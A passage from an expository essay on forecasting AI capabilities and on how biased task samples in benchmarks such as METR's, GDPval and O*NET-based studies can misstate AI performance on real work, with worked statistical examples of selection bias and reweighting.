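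This comes closest to comparing single-task and aggregate forecasts by the same people, but the nine is the sum of the experts' separate forecasts. Nobody asked them how many milestones would happen. No study seems to have asked the same forecasters about both single AI tasks and the pass rate over those tasks, as the quiz experiments did with people's own answers.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

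Researchers have forecast benchmark scores both from trends and by survey. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended the trend in Elo ratings, which rank language models by how often people prefer their answers, and used the relationship between these ratings and benchmark scores to forecast the scores for January 2026. In back-tests on other benchmarks, the method's typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for extending the scores directly by date.

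The survey was run by AI Digest, a website about AI. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives the wording of one question, which asked for the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. The medians and results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
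|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult maths) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high. The benchmark has 500 problems, so luck in the attempts could explain only a point or two of the error. They also forecast 54% for agents with simple supporting software, but the 80.9% result can't be used to test that forecast because it is the best score with any software. Their RE-Bench forecast was so low partly because it assumed little effort to get the best out of the models. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, a year later than it happened, but their 95%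 interval of August 2025 to May 2033 included the actual date.

The trend and the survey erred in the same direction and by similar amounts on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, so combining the two forecasts would have helped little. Averaging across benchmarks helps somewhat. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey medians were off by 10 points on average, while the average of the four medians was about 7 points too low. Four independent errors would typically have cancelled more, though four benchmarks are too few to conclude much.

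OpenAI announced its model o3 during the survey, which affected several of these forecasts at once. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the 413 forecasters answered after the announcement, and AI Digest notes that they generally expected more progress than those who answered before it. The medians would probably have been lower without them.

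### Five problems out of fifteen

An aggregate can also include too few tasks to show whether a forecast was good. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and other forecasters about AI, asked for forecasts of the pass rate on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The experts' median forecast was 14%, and the result was 5 out of 15, or 33%.

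The experts' forecast of 14% was 19 points too low on those 15 problems. If the problems are treated as a sample of hard programming problems in general, the exact 95% interval for the pass rate is about 12% to 62%, which doesn't quite rule out the forecast. A system with a true pass rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about one time in twenty. If the system had solved 50 of 150 problems, the interval would have been about 26% to 41%, which clearly excludes 14%.

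The result itself is also in some doubt. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. If that figure refers to the same 15 problems, AI solved eight of them. With so few problems, a difference of three solved problems between two sources changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points.

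### Errors in the same direction

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked forecasts by experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and himself against about 18 months of AI progress. Most were too low.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
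| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

All four quantities are aggregates over many tasks, customers or workers, so bad luck with a few cases can't explain the errors. The errors also aren't four independent pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious, because faster progress in AI would raise all four quantities. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the faster and the slower trend. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were repeatedly too low.

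Some forecasts were accurate or too high, so raising every forecast would have made some of them worse. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey for 2025, concludes that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

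Asking about a single task would not have avoided the error about the pace of progress. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. An AI system seems to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully confirmed the proof. He calls his estimate "woefully off", but one success can't show that, since about one in 14 events with a 7% chance should happen. His FrontierMath forecast is much stronger evidence that he expected too little progress, because it implied that AI would fail on about two-thirds of the problems, and by September it was failing on 6%.

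## When a sample of tasks can stand in for a wider population

The variance formulas assume that a tester draws tasks at random from the work he wants to know about. In practice, testers often take the tasks that are easiest to find or to grade. If an AI system is better at those tasks than at the rest, its pass rate on the sample will be too high, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't correct it.

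### What makes a sample representative

A sample is representative if its expected pass rate, after any weighting, equals the population pass rate. This is true when, after weighting, a task's chance of being in the sample is unrelated to the system's success probability on it. The sample can differ from the population in other ways, such as having too many tasks from Mondays when the system does equally well on every day's tasks. But if it has too many easy tasks, its expected pass rate will be too high.

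To make sure that a sample of tasks can stand in for a wider population, a tester needs to define the population, use a sampling frame that covers it, know each task's chance of being selected, and weight the results to match the purpose of the forecast.

Defining the population of tasks is difficult. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, breaks each job into tasks. One task it lists for computer scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which Epoch AI points out could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. A tester can't tell from such a description which pieces of work it includes or how common they are.

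The sampling frame is the list or process from which the tester draws tasks. A tester who draws from a firm's record of written requests will miss requests that people make only in conversation.

Tasks don't need equal chances of selection, as long as the tester knows each task's chance and none is zero. A task with a 2% chance of selection stands for 50 tasks in the population, and one with a 10% chance stands for 10. The tester can therefore weight each task by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

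The right weights also depend on what the forecast is for. Suppose half of a firm's tasks are clear-cut, such as plotting a given column of figures, and the AI system passes 80% of them. The other half are ill-specified, such as finding out why sales fell, and it passes 40%. If every task counts equally, the population pass rate is again 60%. But if a clear-cut task takes an hour and an ill-specified one takes three, the pass rate weighted by hours is 50%. If an ill-specified task is worth nine times as much to the firm as a clear-cut one, the pass rate weighted by value is 44%.

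The tester can apply one of these weightings without noticing, through the way he draws tasks. If he picks random moments in the working week and takes whatever task someone is doing, he will draw three-hour tasks three times as often as one-hour tasks. The plain average over his sample then estimates the 50%. To estimate the 60%, he has to divide each task's weight by its length.

### How large the bias is

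Clear-cut tasks are often overrepresented. Epoch AI explains that testers want to run benchmarks automatically, quickly and regularly, which limits them to tasks with a definite end and a clean way to check the result. If a tester collects 1,000 of the firm's tasks and 900 are clear-cut, the expected pass rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, which is 16 points too high.

A task with twice the chance of selection counts twice as much in the expected pass rate. That rate is therefore the average of (chance of selection × success probability) over the population, divided by the average chance of selection. Subtracting the population pass rate gives, when all tasks count equally,

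bias = covariance of selection chance and success probability / average selection chance

The covariance between selection chance and success probability is the average product of their distances from their means. A clear-cut task has an 18% chance of selection (900 out of 5,000) and an ill-specified task has a 2% chance (100 out of 5,000), so the average is 10%. Clear-cut tasks are 0.08 above the average selection chance and 0.2 above the average success probability, and ill-specified tasks are equally far below both. The covariance is therefore 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016, and dividing it by the average selection chance of 0.10 gives the bias of 0.16.

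If the tester weights the tasks, the formula uses each task's selection chance multiplied by its weight. Weighting each task by 1 divided by its selection chance makes this product equal to 1 for every task, so the covariance and the bias are zero.

The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula. With 1,000 tasks, chance adds almost nothing to the error, and the typical distance from the population pass rate is 0.161. Ten tasks drawn at random from all the firm's work have a slightly smaller typical error, 0.155. They also give a better measure of the uncertainty, because the usual 95% interval from the large sample would be narrow, about 73% to 79%, and far above the population pass rate of 60%.

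The bias also changes as AI systems improve, because it depends on how differently a system does on the two types of task.

| System | Clear-cut tasks | Ill-specified tasks | Pass rate on the sample | Population pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Current | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| Later | 95% | 90% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

From the current system to the later one, the pass rate rises by 18.5 points on the sample but by 32.5 points in the population. A forecaster may predict the later sample pass rate perfectly and know that today's sample pass rate is 16 points above the population's. If he subtracts the same 16 points from his forecast, he will still expect a population pass rate of 78.5% when the actual rate is 92.5%.

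### Why a large sample can mislead

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the bias formula for samples that nobody drew at random, such as the people who choose to answer an online poll. The difference between the sample average and the population average is

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where f is the share of the population that is in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the results across the population. The correlation is between a task's result and whether the task is in the sample. The identity holds exactly for any sample, however someone collected it, provided the recorded results are right.

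In the firm's case f is 0.1, so the square root is 3, and σ is 0.49. An error of 0.16 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.11. If the firm had a million tasks and the sample still contained 900 clear-cut and 100 ill-specified ones, the correlation would be about 0.01, but the error would still be 0.16. A tiny correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a small error when the sample is a small part of the population.

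Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He compared a large survey with the actual result and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A margin of error calculated from 2.3 million answers would be 0.06 percentage points, when the appropriate figure is about 5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets make people more confident in wrong estimates.

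Nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because the sample contains no results for what it leaves out. Meng could estimate it only after the votes had been counted, and he suggests using such estimates from past studies to judge how wrong a similar new study might be. A firm could do something like this by testing an AI system on a random sample of last year's tasks and comparing the pass rate with the one on its usual test set. Since the bias changes as systems improve, the firm would have to repeat the comparison periodically.

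A large non-random sample can still be more accurate than a small random one if it covers most of the population. Meng discusses whether to trust a survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate or a non-random record of 80% of the population. Suppose the firm can choose between 60 random tasks and a log of 8,000 of its 10,000 tasks. The random sample has a typical error of 6.3 points. The log's error is the missing share, 0.2, times the difference between the pass rates on logged and unlogged tasks. That difference would have to exceed 32 points for the log to be less accurate.

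In a population of 230 million voters, a 1% survey with a 60% response rate would include about 1.4 million people. If they were selected at random, a difference of 0.2 points between recorded and unrecorded voters would be enough to make a record covering 80% of voters less accurate than the survey. But people who answer surveys rarely are, so Meng has to compare the bias of both sources.

### Repairing a sample with weights

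If the tester knows that half of the firm's tasks are ill-specified, he can give each type half of the weight. The expected result is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, so the bias is gone. However, the estimate is noisier, because half of it now depends on the ill-specified tasks, which make up only a tenth of the sample.

| Tasks | Drawn at random | 90% clear-cut, unweighted | 90% clear-cut, reweighted |
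|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.206 | 0.254 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.161 | 0.025 |

The table gives typical errors. After reweighting, the 1,000 tasks give an estimate about as precise as one from 370 random tasks. With fewer than about twenty tasks, reweighting makes the estimate worse, because half of it then depends on one or two poorly specified tasks.

Reweighting also requires the right share for each kind of task. If the tester thinks that only a third of the firm's tasks are ill-specified, he will get 67% instead of 60%. If testers instead estimate each task's chance of being selected, an estimate that is far too low can give that task an enormous weight. Meng shows that weights add error, and that more unequal weights add more, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to make up for this.

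Reweighting by the correct share of each task type doesn't remove all the bias if selection within each type also favours easy tasks. Suppose clear-cut tasks make up 90% of the sample but only half of the population, and the rest are ill-specified. The system passes 90% of the time on the easier half of the clear-cut tasks and 70% on the harder half. For ill-specified tasks, the rates are 60% and 20%. Within each type, the easier tasks are three times as likely to be sampled, perhaps because their success criteria are quicker to write down. The sample pass rates are then 85% for clear-cut tasks and 50% for ill-specified ones, instead of 80% and 40%. Reweighting lowers the overall estimate from 81.5% to 67.5%, but the true rate is 60%. This removes about two-thirds of the bias and leaves an overestimate of 7.5 points that the tester can't see.

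Reweighting can make the estimate worse. A tester who wants a demanding test might take only the harder half of each type and still end up with 90% clear-cut tasks. His unweighted pass rate would be 65%, close to the true 60%, because his two mistakes nearly cancel. If he then corrects only the mix of types, his estimate falls to 45%.

### Tasks that the frame leaves out

Weighting can't correct for tasks that have no chance of selection. Work that involves confidential data or takes months may be missing from the frame, for example. The tester can still calculate how much the missing tasks could change the pass rate. Suppose the frame leaves out 30% of the population and the system has a 70% pass rate on the rest. The population pass rate would then be between 0.7 × 70% = 49%, if the system failed every missing task, and 49% + 30% = 79%, if it passed them all.

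These bounds require no assumptions about the missing tasks, but they are wide. The gap between them always equals the missing share, so testing more of the covered tasks doesn't narrow it. They also leave out sampling error in the 70% pass rate on the covered tasks. If that rate came from 50 tasks, its usual 95% interval would be about 57% to 83%, and the bounds for the whole population would widen to 40% and 88%.

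Assumptions can narrow the range. If the system is no better at the missing tasks than at the others, the population pass rate is at most 70%. This is plausible when the tasks are missing because they are long or hard to grade. If the system would also pass at least a fifth of the missing tasks, the population pass rate is at least 55%. A reader who disagrees with either assumption can use the wider range.

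A few tests in the missing part can be more useful than many in the covered part. Suppose the tester gets access to ten randomly chosen missing tasks, pays experts to grade them, and finds that the system passes four. The exact 95% interval for the missing part is about 12% to 74%. If the 70% pass rate on the covered part is taken as known, the population pass rate is between about 53% and 71%, a range of 18 points instead of 30.

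A forecaster usually has to give a single figure or a distribution instead of bounds. If he thinks the pass rate on the missing tasks is about 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, his forecast for the population is 61%. The missing part contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, which is part of his shared uncertainty.

### When any task of a given kind will do

Testers who can't draw tasks at random often group them by some attribute and take whatever tasks they can find in each group. A common attribute, which METR also uses, is how long a task takes a skilled person. The testers then apply the success rate at each length to real work of the same length.

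A sample of tasks can stand in for a wider population if, once we know how long a task takes, nothing else about it helps predict whether the system will succeed. Then it doesn't matter which two-hour tasks are in the sample. But if the system is better at clear-cut tasks than at ill-specified ones of the same length, and the tester finds mostly clear-cut ones, the tester will overestimate the system's pass rate at every length.

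The error can be large even if the task lengths in the sample match those in real work perfectly. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on eight-hour clear-cut tasks and on two-hour ill-specified tasks, and that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. If half the real tasks of every length are ill-specified, the system succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks. In a sample where 90% of the tasks of every length are clear-cut, it would appear to succeed half the time on seven-hour tasks.

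A sample grouped by task length can stand in for the wider population even if length misses much of what makes a task hard, as long as the tester's choice within each group doesn't depend on the other things that make a task hard. Drawing tasks at random within each group ensures this. Choosing tasks for convenience can skew the sample toward easier ones, because what makes a task convenient, such as clear instructions or an automatic check of the result, often makes it easier for an AI system too. Clear feedback, for example, lets a system notice its mistakes and try again.

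Matching a sample to a population on a sensible attribute may not be enough to make it representative. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of real freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, each with the price the client paid. Price was only weakly related to how hard a job was for AI, even though one might expect harder jobs to pay more. A sample matched to the freelance market by price could therefore still contain far too many easy jobs. Price is still the right weight for forecasting how much of the clients' money AI could earn.

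A tester can check whether task length is enough by seeing whether anything else predicts success among tasks of the same length. For example, he could have a language model rate how vague each task's instructions are. If vaguer tasks fail more often, he should record vagueness too and weight for it. But if all his two-hour tasks have clear instructions, the check can't show whether vagueness matters for two-hour tasks in real work. He needs at least some tasks of the kind he suspects are missing.

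Recording several attributes makes it more plausible that they are sufficient. Besides length, a tester might record what the work costs, what someone would pay for it, and how much guidance a person had to give the AI. But the tester must also know how common each combination is in the population. Most people know roughly how long their tasks take, but not what share are short, valuable and in need of much guidance. The groups also become small. Three attributes with three levels each make 27 groups, so 100 tasks would leave fewer than four per group on average.

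The attributes also have to be measurable for the whole population. Task length is becoming harder to measure because many people are no longer willing to do long software tasks without AI, and few testers can afford to pay someone to spend weeks on one. Testers could instead measure the combined cost of the human and AI labour that a task takes. This would let people work as they normally do, but testers would have to record the date because AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper.

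Even Al-Haque and Johnson's list of 54 features of coding tasks leaves much of the variation in pass rates unexplained, so a tester could still favour easy tasks among those that look alike on all 54.

### Typical tasks or random ones

A tester could pick a few tasks that seem typical instead of drawing them at random. Researchers have studied a version of this idea for benchmarks, because running a language model on thousands of questions is expensive. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully selected questions are enough to accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions.

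Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to only 50 questions. They used 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models for each. They gave each method the full results of some models, the source models, and tested its estimates on the rest, the target models.

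They did this in two ways. In one, they split the models at random, so the target models were similar to the source models. In the other, they used the weaker half as source models and the best 30% as target models, which is closer to what a tester faces when a better system comes out. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

| Method, with 50 questions | Similar models | Stronger models |
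|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Typical questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Typical questions, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random questions, average corrected by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A program can pick typical questions by grouping those that the source models answered in similar ways, taking the most central question from each group, and weighting it by the group's size. This was no better than drawing questions at random, even for models similar to the source models. Some methods did better on similar models, mostly because they used a regression that learns from the source models how answers to the selected questions relate to the full score. The regression worked at least as well with random questions as with typical ones.

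For stronger models, the regressions were much less accurate than a plain average, because they were fitted to weaker models, whose relationship between answers and scores didn't carry over. Adding questions hardly helped. With 200 random questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only one that beat the plain average on stronger models. It predicts the target model's result on every question from the source models' results, then corrects the average over the sample:

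estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untried questions − average prediction for tried questions)

Here n is the number of questions tried and N the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60% of its 50 questions right, and the predictions average 65% for those questions and 58% for the thousands it did not try. The 50 questions were probably a bit easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to about 53%. If the predictions don't distinguish between questions, the correction is close to zero and the plain average remains. The method can therefore use the weaker models' results without depending on them. It reduced the error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only by an average of 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

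Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain average over twice as many random questions. Their average errors support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 gave 4.0. The errors don't support it for similar models, where the best method with 50 questions gave 2.7 points and 100 random questions gave 3.3.

Better selection methods have the same weakness. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, select questions that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate each other, then predict the score with a more flexible regression. With results from 30 or more source models, this was more accurate than earlier methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. But it tended to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate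 those of the strongest, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models much better or worse than the source models. When they tested it on more powerful models, correcting an average with predictions was again the best approach.

Careful selection also helps little when the aim is to tell similar models apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examines very small selected sets, which some researchers had suggested could have as few as ten questions. With so few questions, no selection method could consistently rank two models that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ranking models with similar scores often took as many as 250 questions, and random samples of that size did about as well as selected ones.

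In all these studies, the population is the benchmark itself. Predicting a model's score on 14,000 questions from its answers to 100 of them doesn't show whether the 14,000 represent anyone's work. For a firm's own tasks, nobody has results from dozens of models to show which tasks are typical, so the tester would have to rely on judgement, which these studies didn't test.

Picking tasks of typical difficulty can also make forecasts wrong, even when the sample matches the population's current pass rate. Suppose a system passes 90% of the time on half of a firm's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so the population pass rate is 50%. A tester picks tasks that the system passes about half the time, so his sample gives the right pass rate today. A better system then raises the log-odds of success by 2 on every task. The pass rate on the tester's tasks rises from 50% to 88%, but the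 population pass rate rises only to 72%, because the easy tasks had little room to improve and the system still fails more than half the time on the hard ones.

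## How representative the task samples used for AI are

To forecast the rebuilding of his web page, Ho relied on METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measured on its own collection of tasks. The trend applies to his page, or to software work in general, only if AI does about as well on that work as on METR's tasks of the same length.

### METR's tasks

The first version of the collection had 170 tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues took 97 of them from HCAST, METR's set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours. Seven more are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take a developer up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain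 a password. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the full HCAST set has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks.

The HCAST tasks are largely based on real work, but METR did not draw them at random from a list of such work. In an early call for contributions, since marked as out of date, METR asked for tasks that take a professional more than two hours, are easy to check for bugs and loopholes, and suit the strengths of AI agents. Asking for long tasks makes the collection harder, but the other two conditions favour tasks that AI does relatively well for their length.

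Kwa and colleagues report that the collection contains little open-ended work because a program scores every task. They also report that no task requires cooperation with other people or AI agents, few punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it. Because the tasks require little background knowledge of a project, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

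Kwa and colleagues tried three AI models on a handful of real issues from one of METR's software projects, and the project's maintainers graded the solutions by hand. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the same issues. The models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than one would expect from the maintainers'. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, and no model managed it in about 30 attempts. On these figures, work that takes an experienced employee two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. A forecaster who applies METR's success rate for two-hour tasks to that work will therefore be far too optimistic. The ratio could be quite different in other projects.

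Kwa and colleagues also repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified. There, the length of task that AI completes half the time doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may come from poor time estimates. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four problems that were estimated to take less than 15. The comparison can't show whether the trend holds for vaguer work, because SWE-bench Verified also contains only well-specified problems that a program can check.

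### Sixteen properties of real work

To find out how much the missing features matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they thought were common in real work and relevant to how well AI does. They include a limited resource, a changing environment, an unfamiliar situation and unstated scoring criteria. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which of these properties each HCAST and research task had. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

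On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. If this trend continued, the success rate on a research paper would be 47 points lower with a messiness score of 9 and 96 points lower with a score of 15. A system that passes 60% of METR's tasks of a given length would then pass 13% of papers that score 9 and less than 0% of papers that score 15. Since a pass rate can't be negative, the trend can't continue that far, and METR has no tasks messy enough to show what happens instead.

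The estimate of 8 points may also be too high, because Kwa and colleagues looked for properties they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, and such guesses can be wrong. In one experiment, they took a task about finding a fact in a report, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the instructions vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had called the document the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that name, which didn't appear in the file.

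Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original data passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result. But messier tasks in the collection also tend to be longer, so messiness only partly explains the low pass rate. The models are also old now. Progress was about equally fast on both halves, with success rates on tasks of less than an hour rising by 40 percentage points in each between January 2023 and May 2025.

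A forecast of when AI will reach some task length depends more on how fast the length doubles than on the length AI can handle now. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if o1 could do 39-minute tasks and the length doubled every 218 days, AI would reach tasks of one working month 4.8 years after o1. This would take 0.6 years longer if o1 could only do tasks half as long, and 4.8 years longer if each doubling took twice as long. They trust the trend more than the figure for any one model, because a sample that happens to be easy makes all models look better. But they have compared the trends only for tasks that a program can score.

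In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors writes that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He also explains that a two-hour time horizon means AI has a 50% chance of completing work that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that AI can work alone for two hours, and AI usually finishes such work much faster than a person would.

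### Work that is hard to grade

The May 2026 essay *Benchmarking real work* argues that METR's tasks and similar ones underrepresent "fuzzy" work, where the goal is unclear or success is hard to check. It gives two reasons to expect overestimates of AI's abilities as a result. Long projects probably contain more fuzzy work than short ones, and AI tends to be better at tasks where it can check its own progress, partly because developers can easily train it on them. Epoch AI similarly notes that the weeks-long software projects that now seem within AI's reach are very precisely specified.

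The reasoning is plausible, but the essay offers little direct evidence for it. The essay reports that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, and calls this "anecdata". METR's ratings offer indirect support, since messier tasks had lower success rates at a given length. The ratings can't show how much worse AI would be at work that only a person can grade, because the collection includes hardly any such work.

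The essay proposes collecting tasks from engineers as they work. An engineer saves the state of the project before starting and writes down roughly what he wants to achieve. When he has finished, an AI model turns his note into full instructions and a list of conditions for judging a solution. An AI agent then tries the task, and the engineer or another AI model grades the result. Because he has just done the work, the engineer should need less than 5% of the time he spent on the task to judge whether the agent's version could replace his own.

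This would bring in a lot of work that benchmarks now miss, but the sample could still be too easy. Engineers write the full instructions after they know the solution, so the instructions may answer questions that were the hard part of the original task. Engineers might also record mostly the tasks that are convenient to save. A firm could prevent this by choosing at random which tasks they have to record. The essay acknowledges that the fuzziest work, such as strategy documents and exploratory research, would probably still be missing.

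### GDPval and the missing economic effects

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 US occupations. Those 44 could be enough to represent the roughly 1,000 occupations listed in O\*NET. If pass rates varied across occupations with a variance of 0.04, as they did across categories in the firm example, choosing 44 at random would add a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points to the overall pass rate. It matters more whether the tasks within each occupation are typical of its work.

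Epoch AI thinks the task samples used for AI are not representative. Hundreds of experts helped make the tasks in GDPval realistic, and by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on them, yet AI's effects on the economy were still muted. Epoch concludes that GDPval, like most benchmarks, contains too many clear-cut tasks.

Slow adoption could explain the muted effects just as well. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in an occupation, people use it for a tenth of those, and each use saves half the time. If all tasks take equally long, AI saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5% of working time. That would be hard to see in economic statistics even if the benchmark were perfectly representative. Effects also had little time to appear, since the paper on GDPval came out only in October 2025.

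Firms can have good reasons not to use a capable system. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, note that it may be difficult or expensive to give AI the information it needs for a task, and that regulation may prevent it. But finding this information is arguably part of the real task. If so, a benchmark that supplies it is unrepresentative, and the two explanations overlap.

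Trials by people who are keen to use AI are better evidence, because a lack of adoption can't explain a failure there. Ho's three attempts failed, and so did all the products that Hong and colleagues graded. This suggests a real gap between benchmarks and work. However, the tasks were chosen partly because they were hard for AI, so these trials probably exaggerate the gap. A better test would use tasks drawn at random from the work of people who already use AI a lot.

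### Tasks from the O\*NET database

Mertens and colleagues started with the whole of O\*NET, so their study covers far more occupations. The table shows how many tasks were left after each step.

| Step | O\*NET tasks left |
|---|---|
| All tasks in the database | 18,786 |
| GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time | 11,768 |
| GPT-5 produced enough suitable examples | 11,536 |
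| Workers had evaluated at least one example by July 2026 | 6,648 |

O\*NET describes tasks in general terms, so GPT-5 wrote specific examples of each task. An example had to be about 150 words or less, contain all the information needed, and require only a text answer. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation picked a task from a list. If they found its example unrealistic or unrepresentative, they got another. They then rated answers from five AI models on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them.

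The 60,845 ratings cover 12,078 examples and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. In 60% of cases, the worker thought a manager would accept the answer without changes. In 49.7%, the answer was rated at least as good as an average worker's, and in 27% it was rated better. These are averages over old and new models of very different sizes, so they don't describe any particular system. For the best models, the rate of acceptable answers on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

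The results cover only short, self-contained writing tasks that GPT-5 created from O\*NET descriptions and that workers recognised as realistic, not all the work in these occupations. The highest success rate, 69%, was in installation, maintenance and repair, where the AI did writing tasks and no physical repairs. Mertens and colleagues say they left out tasks that require opening and editing files or repeated exchanges with other people.

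Checking that each example is realistic doesn't make the whole set representative. The set might still contain too few awkward cases because GPT-5 wrote mostly ordinary ones. The shared format may also hide differences between occupations. The success rates of the 22 job families have a standard deviation of only 5.5 points, or a variance of 0.003, compared with 0.04 in the firm example. The rates also give every rating equal weight, regardless of how much time people spend on the task or how valuable it is.

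We can bound the pass rate for all 18,786 tasks the same way as for a frame that leaves tasks out. If 60% is right for the 62.6% of tasks that passed GPT-4's filter, the overall rate is between 38% (if AI fails all the others) and 75% (if it passes them all). The true figure should be near the lower end, because the filter removed tasks where GPT-4 predicted language models would be of little use. It could be below 38%, because many of the tasks that passed the filter are only partly text, and the study tested only the text part.

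Comparing these results with METR's shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In the quarter of 2024 when GPT-4o came out, the best models passed 60% of the O\*NET examples that take an hour and a half. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o passed half of those that take about nine minutes. Success also fell about four times as steeply with task length in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations and think the kind of task may matter most, since METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a definite solution.

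Another possible reason is that the long O\*NET tasks weren't tested at full length. Workers said some would take more than a week, but the AI models had to answer in at most 700 words. Most answers were well below this limit, so Mertens and colleagues doubt the limit mattered much. Still, a short answer to a week-long task may be closer to a plan or a summary than to the finished work.

If progress continues at the same pace, the study projects that the best models will pass 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. It treats this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. A forecast for a whole job would also have to include the work that the study left out.

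### A task list for AI research

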